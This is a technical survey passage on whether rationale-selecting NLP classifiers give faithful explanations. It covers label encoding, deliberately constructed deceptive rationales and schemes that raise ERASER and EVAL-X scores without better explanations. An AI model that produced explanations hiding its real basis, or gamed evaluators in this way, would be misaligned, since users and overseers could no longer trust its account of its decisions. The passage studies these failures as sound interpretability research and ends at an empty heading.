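The model's output is f(m(x) ⊙ x), where m(x) is the mask that the selector computes from the review x, and f is the predictor. Any two reviews that yield the same selected text therefore get the same output. If someone changes "Gdansk" to "Rotterdam" in sentence 7 of the ferry review and the selector still picks sentences 4 and 9, the predictor outputs "negative" with the same probability, 0.95, because its input has not changed. The architecture guarantees this for every review, without any need for experiments, whereas attention weights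 provide no comparable guarantee.

This exclusion guarantee lets someone who disputes a decision point to a passage that the predictor never received. It also lets a developer tell whether the selector picked the wrong text or the predictor misclassified the right text. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg list both among the uses of a rationale.

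The guarantee has four conditions:

- The mask entry for every hidden word is exactly zero. A word to which HardKuma gives a fractional entry therefore belongs in the rationale.
- The predictor computes its word vectors from the selected text alone. Vectors computed from the whole review would carry information about the hidden sentences.
- The selected text is the predictor's only input. In datasets with questions, the predictor also receives the question. If hidden words leave gaps, it receives the positions of the selected words too.
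- The user sees everything that the predictor received. A display that leaves out punctuation or closes up the gaps hides part of the input.

### What the selector can still pass on

The guarantee applies only to reviews with the same selected text. It does not cover the selector, which reads the whole review. Unselected text has no direct path to the predictor, but it can still affect the output by changing the mask. Suppose someone changes the running time in sentence 10 from two hours to ninety minutes, and the selector then picks sentences 6 and 8 instead of 4 and 9. The output may switch to "positive", although neither rationale contains sentence 10.

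Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example with fixed rules. If a text contains "very good", the selector passes only "very" to the predictor, which returns a score of 1. If it contains "not good", the selector passes only "not", and the score is −0.8. If it contains "good" without either word in front, the selector passes "good", and the score is 0.8. For any other text, the selector passes nothing, and the score is 0. The rationale for "The movie is very good" is therefore "very". The predictor used no other word, so the exclusion guarantee holds. But the score also depends on "good", because a text with "very" and no "good" would get 0.

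### Trojan rationales

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its readers do not expect. They describe three ways in which a rationale could do this:

- The mask carries the label. The selector might pick sentences from the first half of negative reviews and from the second half of positive ones.
- Arbitrary words or characters carry the label, such as commas for "negative" and full stops for "positive".
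- One label is the default. The selector passes on praise when it finds any, and the predictor outputs "negative" whenever it receives something else, such as sentences 2 and 7 of the ferry review.

The first two are forms of label encoding, in which the selector's decision reaches the predictor through the choice of words rather than their meaning. Degeneration can produce such a code by accident, but the selected words do not have to be meaningless, since the position of a sensible sentence can encode the decision just as well.

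To test whether masks carry this kind of information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a recurrent network to predict a model's decision from its mask alone, without any words. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent. Elec is a set of product reviews, and the task in 20 Newsgroups is to sort forum messages by topic.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
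|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | no result | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | no result | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.0 | no result | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | no result | 58.4 |

On IMDB, the jointly trained model's decision could be predicted from its masks 69.1% of the time. If its decisions were evenly split between the two labels, the masks must carry at least 0.11 bits of information about the decision, out of a possible 1 bit. Predictions from FRESH's masks were closer to chance than those from the joint methods' masks on four of the six datasets, but further from chance on Evidence Inference and 20 Newsgroups. FRESH's masks still carry some information about the decision because its importance scores come from a classifier that had already learned the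 labels.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the result shows only that predictors are not guaranteed to ignore the signal, not that any predictor uses it. The masks may also reveal the label only because of where reviewers put their verdicts. If disappointed reviewers tend to open with their verdict and pleased ones tend to end with it, a selector that always finds the verdict will produce masks that reveal the label. The comparison with chance can also overstate how much the masks reveal, since if the model gives one label more often than the others, a network can beat chance by always guessing that label.

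For their second test, which addresses arbitrary characters, they trained a small network to predict the decision from ten numbers, including the counts of commas, full stops, dashes and capital letters and the length of the selected text. For the model of Lei and colleagues on IMDB, the network predicted the decision correctly 57.8% of the time from the rationales and 51.2% from the full reviews. On AG News the figures were 46.8% and 41.4%. For FRESH, accuracy was also higher with the rationales than with the full texts, by one to four points. Selection therefore made these surface features more informative, and the habits of reviewers cannot fully explain that increase. However, selecting real evidence could cause a similar rise, because selecting names in news articles, for instance, also selects capital letters.

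### The dominant selector

A rationale can also mislead when every word in it is relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about Iran's history interesting but says the reviewer was disappointed it was so short. In their example, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label in the training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". The selector infers "negative" from "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the rationale.

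Suppose 60% of all reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative, but the selector passes the word on only when it infers a negative label from other words, and this inference is right 90% of the time. Then 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative, so it learns to treat the word as much stronger evidence of a negative label than it is across all reviews. If someone replaced "Iran" with "Hawaii", the selector would pass on something else, and the output would change.

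A reader would conclude that the model had given too much weight to one mildly critical word, when it had actually marked the film down for its subject. Training on human rationales does not prevent this and could encourage it, because people avoid citing a country as a reason for a bad review, so the selector learns to display the acceptable word while still using the mention of the country.

In another invented example, two models label a long, mixed review of a book holder "positive". One model's rationale is the single word "nice", and the other's covers the product's good and bad points. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the first rationale gives no way to check. The second appears to give one, but it does so only if the selector had not already determined the label.

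Jacovi and Goldberg invented these cases rather than observing them in trained models. A dominant selector's rationales look right, so comparing them with human rationales or running the two tests above may not detect it.

### One word for "positive", two for "negative"

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a model that has the required structure and explains nothing:

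1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete reviews.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier and picks the first word of the review if the result is "positive" and the first two words if it is "negative".
3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's label from the selected words.

For the ferry review, the rationale is "The film", and the predictor outputs "negative" because it received two words. The model should be about as accurate as the original classifier, and the predictor receives only the rationale. A complement predictor does not prevent this, because the selector can include the real evidence along with the code. Zheng and colleagues point out that the extra text even helps to disguise the code.

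In a less obvious version, the selector picks the three most positive or most negative words in the review, depending on which label the hidden classifier chose. If that classifier labelled the ferry review "negative" because of its running time, the rationale might still be "dull", "bored" and "regretted". A single network could then be trained to imitate both the classifier and the selector, and its structure would not show how it was made.

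Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a decision only if people understand how the selector chose it. They compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier passes to its last layer. That layer uses nothing else, so the exclusion guarantee applies there too, yet few people would accept those numbers as an explanation. The comparison goes a little too far, since a person can read a rationale and may notice that it concerns the wrong film, but it does show that exclusion alone is not enough to make a rationale an explanation.

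The construction proves that such a model is possible, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one. A fixed selection rate would also prevent the version that counts words, but not the one that picks three emotional words.

### Small edits and unpredictable selections

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well people can understand real selectors. They trained a HardKuma model and a REINFORCE model on the five-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and each selected about a quarter of the words. They then edited the test sentences by replacing one noun, verb or adjective at a time. They used BERT to generate 30 substitutes for each word and kept only those listed as synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Five graduate students checked 100 edits and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. In all 91 cases, they considered the original rationale still adequate.

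Among edits that left the model's prediction unchanged, 33.5% changed the rationale with HardKuma and 22.6% did with REINFORCE. Usually only one word entered or left the rationale. The edited word itself accounted for 78.3% of the changes with REINFORCE but only 29.6% with HardKuma, where the other changes were often five or more words away from the edit.

Unstable selection is not evidence of a hidden code, because when two words support the label equally well, a small edit can change which one is selected. Some of the edits also broke the grammar, for example by changing "has" to "have", so the selector had a real grammatical change to respond to. The HardKuma result is still a problem for users, because they cannot predict from the edit which part of the rationale will change.

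In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of a model's selections before and after an edit. They then answered 20 questions, choosing in each which of two pairs of rationales the model had really produced. They were right in 45 of 80 answers, or 56%. Guessing would give 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the result is close to chance. However, with so few answers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%, and the students had only ten examples to learn from.

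### Whether the bottleneck closes the channel

The KL penalty of Paranjape and colleagues does not prevent the selector from encoding the label in the mask. The penalty's average over all reviews is an upper bound on the information in the mask, but the bound is too loose. A binary label needs at most 0.69 nats, and the calculated penalty for the ferry review was several times that, between 2.66 and 5.00 nats, when the selector favoured sentences 4 and 9.

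The penalty is added to the loss rather than imposed as a fixed limit, so it also matters whether a code incurs a smaller penalty than real evidence. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured. Suppose the selector encodes the label by always picking sentence 10 in positive reviews and never in negative ones, and selects each of the other nine sentences with probability 0.2. The penalty is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, for a positive review and ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats, for a negative one, which averages 0.92 nats. If the selector instead always picks one verdict sentence in every review and again selects each of the other nine with probability 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 nats for every review, which is higher than the code's average.

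Whether the code lowers the total loss depends on β, the weight on the penalty. If the rest of the text gives the predictor no information about the label, the code lowers the cross-entropy by 0.69 nats and adds 0.92β to the loss, so the total falls when β is below 0.75. With β at 1, a code that uses only the mask can never lower the total loss, because a mask cannot contain more information about the label than it does about the review. The penalty therefore rises by at least as much as the cross-entropy falls. This counts in favour of the bottleneck, but it requires full weight on a penalty summed over all sentences. At the weight of 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues used, the code adds less than 0.01 nats to the loss.

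*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the bottleneck model for label encoding on FEVER. Paranjape and colleagues always give the predictor the claim it has to check, but Holvoet let the selector leave the claim out. Without the claim, a predictor that relies on the meaning of the words should do little better than chance. A BERT model trained on the documents alone reached 56% accuracy.

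Holvoet added a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. With a selection rate of 10%, the best model selected none of the claim and still reached 80% accuracy on the test set. With a rate of 20%, the best model reached 78%. The missing information about the claim must have come from which words the model selected. In one case, the model correctly labelled a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua "supported" from ten words, six of which were "papua".

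The extra penalty encouraged label encoding, but label encoding also appeared without it. In 14 runs of the ordinary bottleneck model, one run selected just 2% of the claim and scored 75%, and another selected 4% and scored 77%. The other 12 selected between 15% and 94%. Ordinary training can therefore lead to label encoding, depending on the random starting point.

These selectors may have marked the words that matched the claim without first determining the verdict. The predictor would then have determined it from whether there were enough matching words. For the claim that the composer Harris Jayaraj is Indian, one model selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. The rationale would still mislead, because a reader cannot tell from those four words that the selector had compared them with a hidden claim. Holvoet looked for a readable pattern in the selections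 and did not find one.

Holvoet also gave the claim-free rationales to a BERT model trained on complete inputs, and it was right only 49% of the time. Supported claims make up 49% of the validation set, so the model probably gave almost every unfamiliar extract the same label, which makes this result weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison with the model trained on documents alone is more convincing, because that model had learned to classify without the claim.

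To address this, Holvoet penalised differences between the predictor's output and that of a frozen full-text BERT on the same rationale. The average accuracy gap between the two fell from 21 to 8 points at a selection rate of 10%, and from 11 to 3 points at 20%. Some improvement was likely because the training targets almost exactly what the gap measures. Agreement with human rationales also rose, which is more independent evidence. But a dominant selector could easily satisfy this penalty, because both networks would classify "disappointed" as negative.

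### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order in a method called predict-select-verify. The predictor first labels the full text. The selector then picks an extract, and the predictor runs again to check that the extract alone gets the same label. The selector cannot pass a code that determines the decision, because the decision comes first. The method also does not reduce accuracy, since the final label comes from the full text.

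Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the extract supports the decision, not that it contains everything the predictor used, or even its main reason. If the predictor labelled the ferry review "negative" because of sentence 10, sentence 4 would still pass the check as long as the predictor also labelled it "negative" by itself. The words "The film" would pass too if the predictor answered "negative" whenever it received too little information. The exclusion guarantee also no longer holds, because the predictor has used the whole review.

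One proposal for making the extracts more informative is to ask why the model chose one label instead of another. In one example, a model filed a story about a software flaw in Siemens phones under science and technology instead of business. When it was given the body without the headline, it chose "business". Adding back any one of three words from the headline, including "Siemens", restored the error. A developer learns much more from this than from a single highlighted passage. However, the smallest addition is found by brute-force search, and in the version the proposal's proponents consider most useful, a person chooses the alternative label and the starting passage.

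Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the model on text with words missing. Such text is unlike ordinary reviews, so the model's predictions may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated the problem by including randomly highlighted texts when they fine-tuned the predictor. This trains the predictor on fragments in general, but a search through many extracts can still find unusual ones that happen to produce the right label.

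The two groups also disagree about the order of selection and prediction. Zheng and colleagues want the selector to collect evidence without favouring either label and leave the classification to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg reply, in effect, that nobody can guarantee this while the selector trains on the labels, because it may predict a label before it selects. They accept that a selector without access to the task could act as a true summariser, but they knew of no existing model of this kind.

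### Selectors that repeat their own choice

Another approach keeps the original order and restricts the selector. A selector is idempotent if applying it to its own selection returns the same selection. Camburu used this property to check the model of Lei and colleagues. If the selector returns the rationale z for the review x, and returns z again for z alone, the predictor receives z both times, so the model gives the same output for the rationale as for the full review.

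The check catches Camburu's example. When the model receives only "very", the input contains no "good", so the model selects nothing and returns 0 instead of 1. But the check misses many other codes. A selector that signals "negative" with a single comma, and must always select something, will select the comma again when it receives only the comma. The word "disappointed" passes in the same way, even though "Iran" remains hidden.

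Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, build idempotence into the model. Their main aim was to classify very long texts without running out of memory. The model cuts a text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and computes a vector eᵢ for each excerpt separately. In the main version, the score for class c is

max over i of (w_c · eᵢ + b_c),

where w_c and b_c are weights that the selector and the classifier share. The excerpt with the highest score for a class is the one the model selects for it, and that score goes directly into the classification. Training takes two passes. The first finds the top excerpts without storing what gradient descent needs, and the second repeats the calculation for those excerpts alone. This works only if both passes select the same excerpts.

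Treat each sentence of the ferry review as an excerpt, and suppose that sentence 4 has the highest score for "negative", 2.1, and sentence 9 comes next with 1.8. Sentence 6 has the highest score for "positive", 0.2. The model selects sentences 4 and 6 and gives "negative" a probability of 0.87. When it selects one excerpt per class, three things follow from the design:

- Running the selector on the selected excerpts returns the same excerpts, because the highest score in the whole text is still the highest among them.
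- Deleting any or all of the unselected excerpts leaves every class score unchanged.
- An excerpt's score for a class depends only on its own text.

The third property rules out the dominant selector across excerpts. If "Iran" is in one excerpt and "disappointed" is in another, "Iran" cannot raise the score of the excerpt containing "disappointed". Most select-then-predict models lack this property because their selectors process each sentence in the context of the others.

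Cadigan and colleagues say the selected excerpts are guaranteed to have the most impact on the decision. This is true in the sense that the excerpts supply the class scores, but removing one does not necessarily have a large effect. For example, if sentence 4 is deleted, sentence 9 replaces it and the probability of "negative" falls only from 0.87 to 0.83. The original rationale therefore omitted some of the evidence. The guarantee also does not cover what happens within an excerpt, so a network could give 256 tokens a high score because of one country's name or a comma.

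A second version of the model passes the selected scores through something like a decision tree. This version is still idempotent, but a selected excerpt no longer corresponds to a particular class, which makes the selection harder to interpret. Cadigan and colleagues used it to predict celebrities' birth years from their tweets because the main version did worse in their preliminary runs.

The restrictions suit tasks where a single passage can be enough to determine the answer. On 20 Newsgroups, the main version was 85.3% accurate, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary BERT, and it set a new best result for predicting an author's occupation. On EURLEX, a set of European legal acts with more than 4,000 possible labels, its F1 was 69.2, compared with 73.1 for BERT. The researchers did not test whether people find the selected excerpts informative.

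## Tests of faithfulness and how they can be misled

Because the architecture leaves these gaps, and most classifiers do not have it at all, researchers also test faithfulness by experiment. They usually delete part of the text and measure how the model's output changes. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used scores of this kind with ERASER. If y is the label that the model predicts for the text x, then

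sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|rationale),

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|complement).

Suppose an ordinary classifier labels the ferry review "negative" with probability 0.92. Given only sentences 4 and 9, it outputs 0.88, and given only the other eight sentences, it outputs 0.55. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. Low sufficiency is good because it means the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text, while high comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction loses support without the rationale. Sufficiency is negative if the classifier is more confident with the rationale than with the whole review.

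Comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the rationale is deleted, can be low even for a faithful rationale. If sentences 4 and 9 of a review make the same point and the rationale is only sentence 4, deleting it leaves sentence 9, and the probability might fall only from 0.92 to 0.85. The score of 0.07 then reflects the repetition in the review, and the classifier may still have used sentence 4.

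Some explanation methods rate every word instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues compute the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average them. On film reviews, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.13 and a sufficiency of 0.10, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random ratings. LIME, which repeatedly deletes words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, did better, with 0.19 and 0.09. But attention agreed better with human highlights, so methods can rank differently on the two kinds of test. LIME also has an advantage on these scores because it rates words by the effect of deleting them, which is what the scores measure.

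### Applying the scores to a select-then-predict model

The predictor in a select-then-predict model never receives the full text, so p(y|x) has to mean the probability that the whole model computes from the rationale. Giving the predictor the same rationale again returns the same probability, so sufficiency is exactly zero. It is zero when the rationale is sentences 4 and 9, and also when the rationale is "The film" and the predictor treats two words as a code for "negative".

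One could instead run the whole model on the rationale, so that the selector chooses again from the shorter text. Sufficiency then measures whether the selector repeats its choice, much like Camburu's check. One could also give the predictor the complete ten-sentence review, but it was trained only on extracts and may respond oddly to the longer text.

Comprehensiveness has a similar ambiguity. If the predictor receives all eight leftover sentences of the ferry review, its input is much longer than the extracts it trained on. If the selector first chooses the best extract from those sentences, a fall in confidence is easier to interpret. The two-word code would then score near zero, because deleting "The film" leaves both verdict sentences for the selector to use. But a rationale that contains real evidence can also score near zero if the review is repetitive.

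### Text unlike the training data

Zheng and colleagues' objection about texts with missing words also applies to these scores. A classifier's confidence may fall after a deletion because the deleted words were evidence or because the remaining text is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues raised this out-of-distribution problem in 2019.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider that argument incomplete. They write that for one particular trained model the cause is not in doubt, since removing the words changed the output. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output on unfamiliar input depends heavily on the model's random starting weights and on settings that its designers chose for other reasons. They call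 explanations based on such output "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg.

In one example, a BERT model classifies the sentiment of single words. To test how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask symbol and compares the outputs. The symbol never occurred in the sentiment training data, so the model has learned no sentiment for it, but every importance score depends on the model's output for that symbol.

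How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from two datasets in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced words with the mask symbol or blocked attention to them. With BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, setting the word vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask symbol did.

The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds shortened texts to the training data. Each text in a batch appears twice with the same label, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. The model therefore learns what to predict from fragments, including how uncertain its prediction should be when a fragment holds no evidence. Training this way lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened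 texts.

It also changed the scores. The table gives results on SNLI, the sentence-inference dataset, with all scores multiplied by 100. Anchors searches for words that almost always determine the prediction, and random search tries many random selections and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, after Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, after Counterfactual Training |
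|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors has the better sufficiency score on the ordinary model, but LIME does after Counterfactual Training, so a comparison of explanation methods can depend on how the classifier handles fragments. Scores are generally worse after the training. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the fragments being strange inputs for the ordinary model, which makes it easier to find selections that push its confidence to one extreme or the other.

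Random search, given about 1,000 runs of the model per text, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If enough random guesses can find a selection of words with an excellent score, many different selections probably have excellent scores, so a good score doesn't show which words mattered.

Counterfactual Training takes little compute, but it requires the ability to train the model, and it explains the newly trained model instead of the one already in use. The training fragments are random, whereas a rationale such as "dull bored regretted" consists entirely of words that express a verdict, so rationales still differ somewhat from what the model saw in training. Hase and colleagues do not claim to have completely removed the influence of the starting weights.

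### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on the altered texts. In ROAR (remove and retrain), Hooker and colleagues delete the supposedly important inputs from all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. The altered texts now resemble the model's training data, but Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a model trained on a selector's masks can learn any code they contain. *Don't be fooled* (2023) adds that retraining takes a lot of computation, because every type of explanation needs its own model.

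Jethani and colleagues prove that training a selector and predictor together under a length penalty creates a strong incentive to encode the label in the choice of features. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector classifies the input and encodes the class in the position it selects. For handwritten digits, ten of an image's 784 pixels would be enough, one for each digit.

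"Have We Learned to Explain?" proves that training the selector and predictor jointly leaves out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. In its medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk of death. The selector can use the blood test to choose the right image and pass only that image to the predictor, which can infer the blood test result from which image it received.

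EVAL-X is an evaluator that cannot take part in such an arrangement. It is a separate network q, trained to maximise

E[log q(y | r ⊙ x)],

where each entry of the mask r is 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of the text. Since the masks are random, the positions of the visible words carry no information about the label in training. Take the earlier selector that picks a full stop in 90 of 100 positive reviews and 10 of 100 negative ones. A predictor trained with it learns that a full stop means "positive" with probability 0.9. EVAL-X meets full stops equally often in both kinds of review and outputs 0.5. If a model is accurate with its own predictor but EVAL-X does badly on the same rationales, the selector has probably encoded the label.

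REAL-X uses the same idea to train a select-then-predict model. Its predictor trains only on random subsets of the inputs, while the selector trains to make that predictor accurate with as few inputs as possible. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, it cannot learn a code in which the choice of inputs itself signals the label.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits against three jointly trained models. L2X selects a fixed number of pixels, and INVASE penalises each selected pixel. BASE-X is the same as REAL-X except that its networks are trained together. The last column shows EVAL-X's accuracy on the same selections.

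| Model | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X selected a single pixel, which cannot be enough to identify the digit, and the 11.4% accuracy is about what guessing achieves. The most useful comparison is between REAL-X and BASE-X, because it isolates the effect of training the predictor separately.

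On artificial data in which one input determined which of the others mattered, REAL-X selected that input every time, while the jointly trained models selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X made more useless selections on one dataset, 10.7% of its choices compared with 1.3% for BASE-X. On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four models' selections for 50 X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first, which is evidence that its selections are plausible but not that they are faithful.

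REAL-X's high EVAL-X scores are partly expected, since its predictor and the evaluator have the same training objective. None of these experiments used text. EVAL-X trains on randomly masked inputs, and a random half of a 500-word review has about 250 words and almost never fewer than 200, so a ten-word rationale is much shorter than anything it trained on. In theory, a perfectly trained evaluator handles every subset correctly, and Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to models trained separately on each subset. But a network may extrapolate less well to very short extracts from long texts.

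Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X is not the model being examined, so its score may not reflect what that model did. Jethani and colleagues' theory allows training the evaluator on the model's outputs instead of the true labels, but the evaluator is still a different network that uses the words in its own way.

### A definition of label encoding

Until 2024, researchers recognised label encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave it a formal definition. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the words at those positions, and Eᵥ an indicator that is 1 if the selector picks exactly v. A rationale encodes the label if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability, the label still depends on Eᵥ once the words are known. For these selections,

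P(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ P(y | xᵥ = a).

The right-hand side is what the words reveal about the label, and the left-hand side is what they reveal when we also know that the selector chose them. In the earlier example of a dominant selector, 60% of all reviews containing "disappointed" were negative, but the figure was 90% among reviews where the selector picked that word. The difference between 60% and 90% is label encoding, even though the word is relevant to the verdict. A selector that always picks the same positions cannot encode anything, because its choice does not depend on the review.

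Puli and colleagues give a similar case with film reviews. Some reviews have the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was …", and others describe the film first. A selector can learn from "not great" that the reviewer disliked the film and then display the stronger word "terrible". The label is right even though "terrible" describes the day.

This definition of encoding is strict. Suppose a selector skips harsh remarks about other films and picks only those about the film under review. The fact that a remark was selected then makes it stronger evidence for the label, so the rationale encodes the label. Most people would want a selector to use context in this way, but the rationale leaves out the words that showed which film the remark was about. Any selector that uses context may encode to some extent, and how much it encodes matters more than whether it encodes at all.

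Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for evaluation methods. A method is a weak detector if the rationales with the best possible score never encode. It is a strong detector if every rationale that does not encode scores above every one that does. They test the methods on an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 when c is 0. One selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy. Also knowing that the selector chose a raises the accuracy to 90%, so this selector encodes.

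The remaining coins do not predict the label, so ROAR gives this selector the best possible score and is therefore not even a weak detector. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. The table shows the scores a perfect EVAL-X would give, measured as the average log-probability of the label in nats (higher is better).

| What the selector displays | Encodes the label | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
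| All three coins | No | −0.33 |
| a if c is 1, otherwise b | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

EVAL-X counts as a weak detector because displaying everything scores best and does not encode. But when the selector is allowed to display only one coin, the encoding selector scores best. Rationales are always limited in some such way, so the guarantee for unlimited selections helps little in practice. REAL-X has the same problem, because training a selector for a high score under a length penalty may again lead it to encode.

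Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it is a strong detector. It builds on the average mutual information between Eᵥ and the label given the selected words, which measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the words themselves. This measure is zero only for rationales that do not encode, and it is 0.15 bits for the coin selector. They used STRIPE-X to find label encoding in explanations that a large language model produced for film reviews.

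Strong detection may be stricter than a user wants. It requires a score to rank "always c", a selector that reveals nothing about the label, above one that shows useful coins but also encodes a little. Encoding is also hard to measure in text. The same words seldom recur in the same positions, so a network has to estimate the probabilities, and its errors affect the score.

### Better scores without better rationales

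Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set out to raise the ERASER scores of existing classifiers without improving their rationales. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) Their method relies on the fact that rationales and complements look different from complete texts. They train a BERT model, the case detector, to tell them apart, and wrap it around the classifier:

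1. If the input looks like a complete text, the original classifier labels it as usual.
2. If it looks like a rationale for "negative", the wrapper outputs "negative" with probability 1.
3. If it looks like a text from which someone has removed a rationale for "negative", the wrapper gives "negative" a probability of 0.

The same rules apply to "positive". On the ferry review, the wrapped classifier would still output 0.92 for the full text, but 1 for the rationale and 0 for the complement. Sufficiency would improve from 0.04 to −0.08 and comprehensiveness from 0.37 to 0.92. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals p(y|rationale) − p(y|complement), because p(y|x) cancels. This difference cannot exceed 1, and the wrapper reaches 1 whenever the case detector is right.

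The table shows the effect on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so the sufficiency figures here are converted to ERASER's definition. The integrated gradients method rates words by how the model's output responds to gradual changes in the input.

| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
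|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The rationales and the predictions for complete reviews stayed the same. With the wrapper, even random words scored better on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it. (The paper prints the same figures for random words on film reviews and on BoolQ, so one row is probably a copying error.) Sufficiency had little room to improve, because the original classifier already gave its label an average probability of 85.8% from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness had plenty of room, because the classifier also gave the label 77.7% from the complement.

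The experiment shows that the scores depend on how a model treats texts that no user submits, so two models that behave identically on real reviews can have very different scores. Few developers would build this wrapper on purpose, but a method that trains a model to score well could unintentionally push it toward the same behaviour.

Hsia and colleagues also built rationales that encode the label and still pass EVAL-X. They count a rationale as passing if the evaluator's accuracy is within 10% of the classifier's. One of their schemes works as follows:

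1. An ordinary classifier labels the complete review.
2. For each word in the review, the scheme divides the word's frequency in training reviews with that label by its frequency in the others.
3. The words with the highest ratios become the rationale.

If "dull" is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, its ratio is 4 for a negative prediction and 0.25 for a positive one. The displayed words need not have influenced the decision, as in Zheng and colleagues' version with three emotional words, but EVAL-X still correctly classifies "dull" as negative.

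The classifier was 92.5% accurate on film reviews. EVAL-X reached 83.7% from ten words chosen in this way, 89.4% from twenty and 92.4% from a hundred. The ten-word result only just passes, and its standard deviation was 5.4 points across evaluators trained from different starting points. With a single word, EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate, so very short rationales of this type fail the test.

The other scheme uses the evaluator directly. After the classifier predicts a label, the scheme tries the words of the review one by one until it finds one for which EVAL-X outputs that label. With access to the evaluator's weights, EVAL-X's accuracy equals the classifier's. Without access, one can use the public training procedure to train several copies of the evaluator and let them vote. With four copies, EVAL-X's accuracy was 80.0% for ten words and 91.0% for a hundred.

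These results do not contradict those of Jethani and colleagues. EVAL-X detects selected inputs that mean nothing by themselves, such as a black pixel in the corner of an image. Words chosen by their frequency do predict the label, so EVAL-X gives no reason to reject them. It cannot detect that the classifier made its prediction first and that the words were then selected to match. The scheme still encodes the label by the definition of Puli and colleagues, because in a mixed review it shows only the words that support the prediction.

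### Whether good scores identify useful rationales

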